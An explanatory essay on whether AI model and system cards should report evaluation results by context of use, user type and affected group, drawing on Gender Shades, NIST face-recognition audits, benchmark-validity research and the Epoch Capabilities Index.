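# Reporting AI model evaluations by context of use, user type and affected group

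## Model cards, average scores and results by group

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing its intended uses, test results and limits. Developers of the largest language models often publish a longer document, the system card, which also covers the safeguards around the model. Both contain test scores, which are usually averages over many questions. Researchers, developers and regulators disagree about whether these documents should also give results for particular uses and particular groups of people, and about who should produce those results.

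### Benchmarks and aggregate scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on several models to compare them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, defines the term in nearly the same way, as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, add a third element, the phenomenon that the task and metric together represent. Their example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the key. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact match at least in part.

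An aggregate score is one number that averages results over all test items, regardless of whom or what they represent. With exact match, it is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, so a model that gets 915 out of 1,000 right scores 91.5%. *New Report*, a February 2026 note on the statistics of AI evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that evaluators use this figure to answer two different questions. They may want to know "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, or "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. A buyer mostly cares about generalized accuracy, and only if the wider population resembles the questions the buyer's own staff will ask.

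A plain average weights every item equally, so each topic or group of people counts in proportion to its number of items. Those proportions may not match anything outside the test. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took their items solely from readily available datasets. The mix affects the average because some items are harder for models than others. When NIST analysed the answers of 22 language models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the chemistry questions were harder for the models than the physics and biology ones. The same models would score lower if the test had a larger share of chemistry questions.

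A headline score shows readers little of this structure. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks, to accuracy on the advanced-mathematics part of one benchmark, MATH-500, within one published collection of tests. The paper recommends that every score come with a path like this from the headline to the specific measurement. Its paths divide tasks by subject, programming language and category of risk. To divide results by people, an evaluator also has to know who asked the question or whom the answer concerns, and a list of word problems with an answer key does not contain that information.

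### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages that includes a model's intended uses and its test results by group. The paper's two worked examples were narrow models, a detector of smiles in photographs and a classifier of toxic comments. Developers have since adopted the format for general-purpose models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page lists dozens of them and defines them as "simple, structured overviews" of a model's design and evaluation.

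A system card describes a model and the system around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact, so a description of the model alone will miss it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, covers a single model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so describing only the model would not distinguish it from Mythos.

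Writers do not always distinguish between "model card" and "system card". *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, uses both terms for the document it reviews, which it says is more than 200 pages long. These documents also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and corrected the model's health scores on 22 September after finding a mistake in how it had set up the tests.

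Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for developers comparing models, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model that somebody else deployed without asking them, who might use the card to seek a remedy. Google DeepMind says in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it hopes fuller information will help developers who build on the model. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), a plan for a draft standard on documentation, lists regulators, end users, organisations that host models and "impacted parties" among those with an interest. One document cannot easily serve all these readers, because they need different information. A procurement officer wants to know which model to buy, while a rejected job applicant wants to know how often the model wrongly rejects people with a similar background.

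### Use, user and affected person

When an employer uses a language model to sort job applications, the developer is the company that trained and released the model. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model for a particular purpose. The recruiter who types in the instructions is the user. The applicants are affected people, those whom the model's output affects whether or not they use it, and many of them will never know that a model read their application.

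Documentation can break results down by use, by type of user or by affected group, and these are easy to run together.

A use is a task in a setting, so sorting applications for warehouse jobs and drafting rejection letters are different uses. OpenAI reports Astra's results on both HealthBench, a general test of health conversations, and HealthBench Professional, which covers the ways clinicians use a model. Astra scored 58.3 on the general test and 64.7 on the clinicians' test, which is 1.3 and 4.2 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI thinks the general test is close to the limit of what it can detect in leading models, so the larger gain on the clinicians' test may not mean that Astra improved more for clinicians than for everyone else.

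Types of user differ in age, language, profession or experience with AI. The Astra card has results for users under 18 in six categories, such as self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases and scored the answers against stricter rules that apply only to teenagers, so the results can't be compared with an adult score to show whether teenagers get worse answers. That comparison needs a disaggregated evaluation, in which the evaluator applies the same measure to everyone and reports the results separately for different groups or conditions. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that people commonly read a gap in such results as evidence of unfairness, and that this reading is unreliable in many cases.

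In the hiring example, the affected groups are applicants grouped by sex, age, disability, or two characteristics together. A group defined by two characteristics, such as older women, is called intersectional. Results for users can't replace results for applicants, because the model might serve recruiters of every age and background equally well and still reject too many older applicants.

Statements of intended use can be very broad. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the model as well-suited for "users, developers, and enterprises" and lists as examples coding, agentic workflows (multi-step jobs the model does with software tools) and enterprise processes lasting several weeks. A tester would struggle to decide from that description whom to include in a test. NIST has proposed a template with more specific fields for who deploys the model, who stands to benefit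 from it or be affected by it, and how it performs on "aggregate and disaggregated performance metrics".

### False positives and false negatives

Many uses that affect people end in a yes or a no. The model flags a benefit claim as fraudulent or lets it through, and the claim really is fraudulent or it isn't. That makes four possible outcomes:

| | Claim is fraudulent | Claim is honest |
|---|---|---|
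| Model flags it | True positive | False positive |
| Model lets it through | False negative | True negative |

The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the model wrongly flags, calculated as false positives / (false positives + true negatives). The false negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims that it misses, calculated as false negatives / (false negatives + true positives).

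Accuracy counts false negatives and false positives together. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent. One detector misses 60 of the fraudulent claims and flags 40 honest ones. Another misses 10 and flags 90 honest ones. Each makes 100 mistakes, so each is 90% accurate, as is a detector that never flags anything. But the first detector has a false negative rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 4.4%, while both rates are 10% for the second. An agency worried about losses would presumably choose the second, but an honest claimant would prefer the first, which is less than half as likely to flag their claim.

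Mitchell and colleagues write that the people who run a surveillance system may care most about what it misses, while the people it watches may care most about false alarms. They recommend that developers list all the error rates and explain which ones they prioritized.

### Two models and two groups

An invented example shows the effect of averaging over people. Model 1 is right 95% of the time for group A and 60% of the time for group B, while Model 2 is right 91% of the time for both. On a test set that is 90% group A and 10% group B, Model 1 has the higher average score, 91.5% to 91%, despite its much lower accuracy for group B.

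| | Group A | Group B | Average with 10% B | Average with 60% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 74% |
| Model 2 | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Model 1's test score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5, half a point higher than model 2's, so anyone choosing by the average would choose model 1. If 60% of a deployer's users are B, model 1's accuracy there is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74, and model 2's is still 91. Per thousand cases, model 1 makes 260 mistakes and model 2 makes 90.

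Model 1's average falls by 0.35 points for each percentage point that B's share of the population rises. Once that share exceeds 4/35, or about 11.4%, the average drops below 91% and the ranking flips. B makes up 10% of the test set, just low enough for model 1 to rank higher.

A careful reader could have worked out very little from the 91.5% alone, even knowing the make-up of the test set. The model would average 91.5% if it were always right for A and right for B only 15% of the time, or if it were always right for B and right for A about 90.6% of the time. Every combination between those two is also possible. In a population that is 60% B, the model's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 49% to 96%.

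A reader who has the group results can calculate overall accuracy for any population by multiplying each group's accuracy by its share of that population and adding the products. Someone who has the individual test items can get the same result by weighting each item by its group's new share divided by its old one. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) describes this ratio for training models, and it also works for scoring them. Here each A item gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each B item a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6. A weight of 6 on a small number of items also magnifies the effect of chance on their results.

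This calculation assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same in the new setting and only the proportions change. The B items in the test might have come from fluent English speakers, however, and if a hospital's B users write in their second language, 60% is the wrong figure to use for them. Pfohl and colleagues show that results by group may also be invalid when people's characteristics or the outcome itself affected who was included in the test data, unless the evaluator can state how the selection worked. A deployer can reduce the risk by using finer groups, such as second-language speakers within B, if somebody has tested them. The deployer also needs to know the proportion of each group among its own users, which it may have to guess for a public chatbot.

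The arithmetic also doesn't determine which model to prefer when the groups' interests conflict. Moving from model 1 to model 2 lowers group A's score by four points and raises group B's by 31. If 90% of the people are in group A, the move slightly lowers the average, but someone might still think it right.

### Who should supply the results

NIST's 2026 draft guide to running benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is intended mainly for technical staff at deployers, developers and third-party evaluators. The dispute is largely over which of these three parties should produce results for particular uses and groups.

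Some think developers should report results by intended use and by group in the documents they already publish. Others think developers should report general scores and leave context to deployers, who know what the model will do and for whom. A third group would give the work to independent evaluators, because developers have an interest in how their own results look. Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it.

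Much of the disagreement is about facts. If average scores seldom hide large differences between users, results by group would cost a lot to produce and add little. If benchmark scores predict what people achieve with a model, general scores may be enough for most deployers, but people who are affected by the model and never use it might still need separate results. Publishing differences between groups could also mislead more than it informs unless someone can measure and interpret them. The law may already require some of these disclosures, in which case it matters whether anyone makes them.

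## The case for reporting results by use and by group

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that label a photographed face as male or female. Their results clearly show what an average can leave out, and Mitchell and colleagues cited those results a year later among their reasons for proposing model cards.

### Gender Shades

The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a computer-vision company based in China. None of the companies documented its product's accuracy on an existing test for this task, and the Face++ terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

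Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at the photographs already used for such tests. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin. In Adience, a benchmark for guessing sex and age, 86.2% did. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and lighter-skinned men 59.4%, so the researchers built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with very different typical skin colours. A dermatologist placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale of skin types that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

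They ran the products in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of faces that each one misclassified.

| | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's product was right 93.7% of the time overall, but it got one in five darker-skinned women wrong and no lighter-skinned men wrong. Someone who saw only the overall figure would have had no reason to suspect this difference. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes, depending on the product.

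The older test sets would have made the products look even better. If Microsoft's error rates for the four groups stayed the same, its overall error rate on a set with IJB-A's mix of people would be 0.044 × 20.8 + 0.160 × 6.0 + 0.202 × 1.7 + 0.594 × 0 = 2.2%, about a third of its rate on the parliamentarians.

Breaking the results down by one characteristic at a time would not have been enough either. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, its lowest error rate for any of the four groups. Reporting by skin color alone would have combined these into a 16.5% error rate for darker faces, compared with 4.7% for lighter ones, and made the problem appear to affect darker-skinned people in general.

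Poor photographs might have caused the gap, because portraits from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this on the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no other mistakes, and the other two products also did worst on that group. The set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so comparisons with them are weak. The researchers concluded that image quality could not fully explain the gap. They left open whether skin colour itself was the cause, because it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting as male or female that were rare in the products' training data.

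### Later audits

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women. Kairos had an overall error rate of 6.60%, close to Microsoft's 6.3% in the first audit. These results fit the idea that publishing group results pushes developers to improve them, although without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos it is hard to know how much the three named companies would have improved anyway.

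Labelling a face male or female is a different task from face recognition, which compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, pointed out that people were widely citing work like *Gender Shades* as evidence against face recognition, which it had not tested. The NIST researchers ran 189 recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs from US government files. False positive rates, which measure how often an algorithm matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three.

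The gaps also differed from one algorithm to the next. On good-quality photographs, false positive rates were generally highest for East Asian and East and West African people, but a number of algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. Some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. A buyer therefore needs results for the particular product rather than a general rule about face recognition. NIST has kept publishing such results, and in March 2025 it updated the table of error rates by age, sex and race on its *FRTE Demographics* page.

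UK police make around 25,000 face searches a month in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, the algorithm returned a match in over 99% of searches for people who were in the database. The test itself, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), also measured how often searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match. That rate depends on the threshold, the degree of similarity at which the software counts two faces as a match. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 2.7% overall, 0.04% for white people, 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

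At a threshold of 0.9, the National Physical Laboratory found no false matches for anyone. But the software then missed more of the people who were in the database, finding 97.9% of Asian subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. The gap between groups had moved from false matches to missed matches, which is why Grother and colleagues want both error rates reported for every group at the same threshold.

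UK police have faced this trade-off. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the order the next month after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Officers check possible matches by eye, so a false match does not lead straight to an arrest, and the Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm. Still, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had regular contact with the Home Office and the police but learned of the bias only in the week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

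### The 2019 template

Mitchell and colleagues objected that errors like these came to light only after companies had deployed their models and the people harmed had complained. Their template is meant to get models tested earlier. It has nine sections, and the case for reporting by use and by group rests mainly on those on intended use, factors, metrics and results.

The developer describes the model's intended use as broadly or narrowly as it likes. A plant-recognition model might cover the whole world or only the Pacific Northwest. The developer also states who the model is for, such as hobbyists or businesses, so that readers can infer what kinds of input it can probably handle. It then lists out-of-scope uses, which Mitchell and colleagues modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is a warning against using a model on texts of fewer than 100 tokens (the word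 fragments that language models process).

Factors are the conditions that might change how well the model works. They include groups of people, instruments such as the camera and lens used to take a photograph, and environments such as dim light or humid air. The developer first lists the relevant factors, those it can foresee making a difference, and then the factors it tested. If the lists differ, it has to explain why. For example, skin type matters for face detection, but a developer may have no photographs labelled by skin type to test on. Mitchell and colleagues expected such labels to stay scarce until reporting by group became standard.

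This rule may be the most useful part of the template for a general-purpose model, because the developer of such a model could never test every relevant factor. It lets readers tell whether the developer found no difference or did not look for one. But the template does not say what counts as a good reason, so a developer could write "no suitable data" under every factor every year.

In the metrics section, the developer explains which measures it chose, where it set any decision threshold and how uncertain the figures are. Ideally, a digital card would let readers move the threshold with a slider and watch the error rates change, which would have suited the British police case well. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest using more than one test set. If a model will serve a workplace of similar people, the developer might test it once on people like them and again on children, the elderly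 and others on whom it may perform worse.

The results section then gives performance for each factor separately and for combinations of factors. To explain why combinations matter, Mitchell and colleagues describe a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The women the company hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. The judges reasoned that because the company hired many women and many Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women.

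How far developers follow the template is a separate matter, which a later section covers.

### The two example cards

The first example card describes a model that detects smiles. Mitchell and colleagues tested it by age and sex on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for the other groups, and it missed real smiles more often in men overall than in women. On the card, they recommend the model for light-hearted uses such as drawing cartoon smiles on pictures, especially for younger audiences, and warn against using it to detect emotions. They also list race, skin type, camera and lighting as factors that might matter, and explain that no public set of smile photographs had labels for them. Readers can therefore see that the card lacks results for skin type, the characteristic that had made *Gender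 Shades* famous.

The other card describes TOXICITY, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit built in 2017 to estimate how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on artificial sentences, made by inserting different identity words into the same templates. The templates avoid an imbalance in real comments, which contain more abuse about some groups than about others. For each word, they calculated pinned AUC, which measures how well the classifier separates toxic comments from harmless ones when comments about that group are mixed with comments about others.

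Version 1 did badly on several words, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Some users had already noticed the problem. After the developers made changes, version 5 performed much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues think the team might have found some of the bias earlier if it had needed to fill in a card at launch. The groups in this test are the people a comment mentions, who may not be using the classifier. The card warns that the test sentences, being artificial, cover only a small set of very specific comments.

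Each model performs a single task, yet both cards are still incomplete. A developer of a general-purpose model would have many more factors to list.

### The argument and its missing step

The argument for reporting by use and by group has three premises:

1. How well a model works varies with the people involved and the setting.
2. Readers of the documentation are choosing a model for a particular setting, or want to know how it treats people like them.
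3. They cannot work out that variation from an average.

The audits establish the first premise for software that analyses faces. A later section describes experiments that test whether it also holds for people who talk to chatbots. The second premise is hard to dispute for a hospital or a police force, though less so for someone who wants an all-purpose assistant.

The third problem follows from the arithmetic of averages, but publishing more detailed results would partly solve it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that overall benchmark scores give too little evidence of what the tests measure, and calls for developers to publish results item by item. Readers could then calculate some breakdowns, such as by subject. They still could not break results down by group where the items include no information about people.

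Even if all three premises are true, they show only that someone should measure the variation and publish it. The case for developers doing this also requires that they are well placed to do the work and that the benefit justifies the cost. The audits are awkward evidence for that case because outsiders produced the group results, except that Gebru worked for Microsoft, one of the three companies tested. She ran *Gender Shades* from Microsoft's research arm with Buolamwini, who was at MIT, and government laboratories in the US and the UK ran the tests of face recognition. The best reply is that a developer has the model before anyone else does and can test it before it harms anybody, while Buolamwini and Gebru could test only what was already on sale.

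### Drug trials and crash-test dummies

Mitchell and colleagues support their proposal by comparing it to practices in car crash testing and drug trials. Crash testers introduced dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug makers that ran trials only on men set doses too high for women. According to the paper, the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trial results by age, race and gender in 1998.

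The comparisons support the basic point. In both industries, an established test gave a reassuring result because of who it included or left out, and people discovered the problem through injuries. A test set has the same fault when darker-skinned women make up 4.4% of it.

Drug trials and crash tests are a weaker guide to what an AI developer should publish. A drug has a stated purpose and dose, and a crash test measures something everyone agrees is bad, but a language model has no fixed list of purposes, and whether its answer was good may depend on who asked. Drug trials also routinely record each participant's sex and age, which usually can't be done for a text benchmark. And a drug's effect on the body stays the same from year to year, while TOXICITY changed a great deal between versions 1 and 5, so a developer would have to repeat the breakdown for every release.

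The drug example also suggests that a reporting rule can be slow to help. Mitchell and colleagues date the rule to 1998, and one of the sources they cite for overdosing is a 2013 notice in which the agency lowered the recommended dose of some sleeping pills containing zolpidem.

### Benchmarks and general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that the scores developers present as measures of general ability do not measure it. This objection is more basic than the earlier complaint that averages leave things out. The title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has rooms for arbitrary categories, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

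The objection concerns construct validity, or how well a test represents what it is supposed to measure. Raji and colleagues examine two famous benchmarks, ImageNet and GLUE. ImageNet's creators hoped their huge collection of labelled photographs would map "the entire world of objects". Yet 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India. Other researchers had found that a version built from Hindi searches would contain very different pictures of weddings and spice. GLUE, a benchmark for "general language understanding", was in English only. Its creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down largely by practical criteria such as licensing. A high GLUE score therefore shows only that a model can do the tasks they selected.

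A score averaged across tasks is hard to interpret, because the same percentage can be good in one use and useless in another. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. Companies have nevertheless used general scores to promote their products. In 2021, when a model scored above the human baseline on SuperGLUE, the successor to the GLUE language benchmark, Microsoft called it a milestone toward general AI.

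Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for specific tasks in a stated context, rather than try to fix general benchmarks by adding to them. For broader questions they would use other methods, including audits, error analysis and results by group. This raises a difficulty for the model card proposal, which Raji also co-wrote. Splitting a GLUE score by group would produce several scores, none of which would measure general understanding of language. On this view, a developer has to specify the use before comparing groups, because otherwise it is unclear what the comparison measures.

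### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

A test designed for a specific use can still leave out important context. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide risk evaluation into three layers, each taking in more context than the last. They all worked at Google DeepMind, so a developer's own researchers were arguing for more extensive evaluation than developers usually did.

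Evaluators can study false information, for example, at three layers. At the capability layer, they measure how often the model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study people using the model, because whether people believe false statements depends on who they are, what they are using the model for, and whether the product clearly labels its output as artificial. At the systemic impact layer, they study whether false statements damage public knowledge, which depends on such things as whether a society has institutions that check facts.

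Capability tests, user studies and systemic evaluations can all reveal differences between people. An evaluator can test a model's capabilities in several languages, or with prompts about several groups, without recruiting users. Finding out whom a product works well for requires real users, preferably in the hospital or police unit where they will use it. Systemic evaluation covers how benefits and risks are distributed, including among people who never use the model. Weidinger and colleagues note that these effects may stay unknown until after release, because before then evaluators have only forecasts and comparable technologies to go on. A model card published at launch can therefore include capability results and perhaps some user studies, but little firm evidence about effects on society.

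An October 2023 review collected the safety evaluations its authors knew of, and most were at the capability layer. Several of the tests for discriminatory bias covered only binary gender or skin colour, leaving out disability, age, religion, nationality and class.

### Measurement validity for general-purpose models

Researchers have since restated these arguments for large language models, drawing more on the social sciences. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that AI researchers tend to jump from a vague concept straight to a test. They want evaluators to first write down exactly what they mean by the concept. An evaluator who had to define "gives good medical advice" would have to decide whether the advice is for a doctor or a patient, and so would consider use and user from the start. In a 2025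 review, Bean and colleagues turned similar advice into a checklist for people who build tests.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that broader conclusions from a score require more assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, and a clinic wants to conclude that its patients can rely on the model. The clinic has to assume that the exam covers what patients ask about, that patients describe their symptoms as clearly as the exam does, and that the result holds for its older patients and those who speak little English. Unlike a higher exam score, results by use and by group provide evidence for some of these assumptions.

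*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that even good evidence that a model has a capability does not show that its benchmark result will hold in practice. The clinic might be right that the model knows medicine but wrong about what will happen in the waiting room. After reviewing 52 studies of evaluation practice, Reuel and colleagues likewise describe results as provisional and dependent on context.

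Group results can fail the same tests of validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models, since two tests of the same concept should rank models in a similar order. Tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. The worst example for this debate is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that is often the only bias benchmark in the documents accompanying new commercial models. When scored by accuracy, BBQ ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. A developer that adds a BBQ score to its system card to report on groups may mostly be reporting another measure of reasoning.

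The same study also found that benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability did, which complicates the case for detailed reporting. The tests may be poor at telling capabilities apart, but much of what they measure could also be shared across capabilities, in which case a general score would be more informative than Raji and colleagues allow. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, defend generality as something evaluators can measure by testing how broadly and reliably a model performs across many tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) accepts that no fixed benchmark can represent everything people do with a language model, but proposes measuring underlying abilities to predict how a model will do on new tasks.

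## The case for general scores, with context left to deployers

The opposing view is that developers should publish general scores, measured the same way for every model, and leave deployers to test models for their particular uses. A hospital would use the general scores to draw up a shortlist, then try those models on its own records with its own staff and patients. The arguments for this division of work come from writers who were mostly discussing other topics, such as how to track AI progress or prevent misuse, and some apply here better than others.

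### An open-ended list of uses

A language model will attempt almost any task a person can type. Suppose a developer chose 20 uses and divided the results for each by six age bands, two sexes and ten languages. That would produce 20 × 6 × 2 × 10 = 2,400 results, and including disability or more uses would add to the total. The developer has to limit the list but has no obvious rule for deciding what to leave out.

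People who build benchmarks for professional work already disagree about how to choose which occupations to test. Some choose them by their share of the economy or from a US government list of jobs. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call that a mistake, because AI does not affect all work evenly. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 domains where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate, which someone whose benefits or tenancy depended on a model's output would probably have chosen first.

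*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues on more theoretical grounds that no general-purpose model can satisfy the formal definitions of fairness that researchers developed for narrow uses, such as predicting who will default on a loan. One of these definitions, group fairness, requires some measure of a model's behaviour to be equal across groups. The paper argues that each combination of population and use has its own requirements, and that a product built from several fair models may not be fair itself. If that is right, no table of group results could certify a language model as fair. A developer could still report how the model does in a few uses, which is all that a model card requires.

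Developers choose contexts all the time, which is the best reply to the charge of arbitrariness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises Fable for coding, finance and the sciences. Anthropic also sorts users by type, letting organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Developers could at least test their models for the uses they advertise.

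Usage data could extend the list. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use the language models for tasks such as literature reviews, writing and coding. A developer that runs its own chatbot can also count the kinds of requests it receives.

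This reply works better for uses than for groups, because counting questions about rashes does not show whether the answers are worse for older people or people with darker skin. Developers also tend to advertise what their models do well, so a list based on advertising and usage would be skewed. But readers could see how the developer had compiled the list and object to it.

### Twenty-two documents that are hard to compare

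A buyer choosing among a dozen models needs the same measurement for all of them, and developers do not supply it. In September 2026 the newsletter Free Systems tried to fit the most useful findings about each leading model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (2026) describes the difficulties. Campsie, Hall and wisdom gathered 22 model and system cards and some supporting pages, about 476,000 words in all, and the system cards averaged about 30,700 words.

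The differences between the documents were as much of an obstacle as their length. Cards had anywhere from a handful to dozens of quantitative tests, and some mostly covered capabilities while others mostly covered safety. Even when two developers ran the same benchmark, they might have used different versions, task subsets or tools, or one might have let its model reason for longer. Two releases could therefore each include a long table of results but few that a reader could compare.

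The test setup alone can change a score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that tests whether models can learn unfamiliar games. According to EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs it scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and at 99.9% with a different adapter. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. If someone compared that figure with a rival's score from the standard harness, the difference would mostly reflect the software.

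Reporting results by context could make models even harder to compare if each developer picked its own groups. If one developer reported on nurses who write in Spanish and another on teenagers who write in Hindi, readers could not compare the two models on either group. An agreed list of groups would solve this, just as an agreed setup would make ARC-AGI-3 scores comparable.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

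The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round part of the problem by merging many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adapted the method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

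1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes:

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
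| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch's software estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the known scores. A benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks. Although these estimates depend on each other, overlaps between tests determine the values. If models X and Y took one test, and Y and Z took another, the index can compare X with Z although they have no test in common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* lists such comparisons among the index's main attractions. Epoch sets the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

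Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* counts 59 benchmarks in the index and scores for 264 models. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous high of 169, Bogaart and colleagues report. GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched it. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 both scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch also estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another, which a buyer could not get from system cards. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

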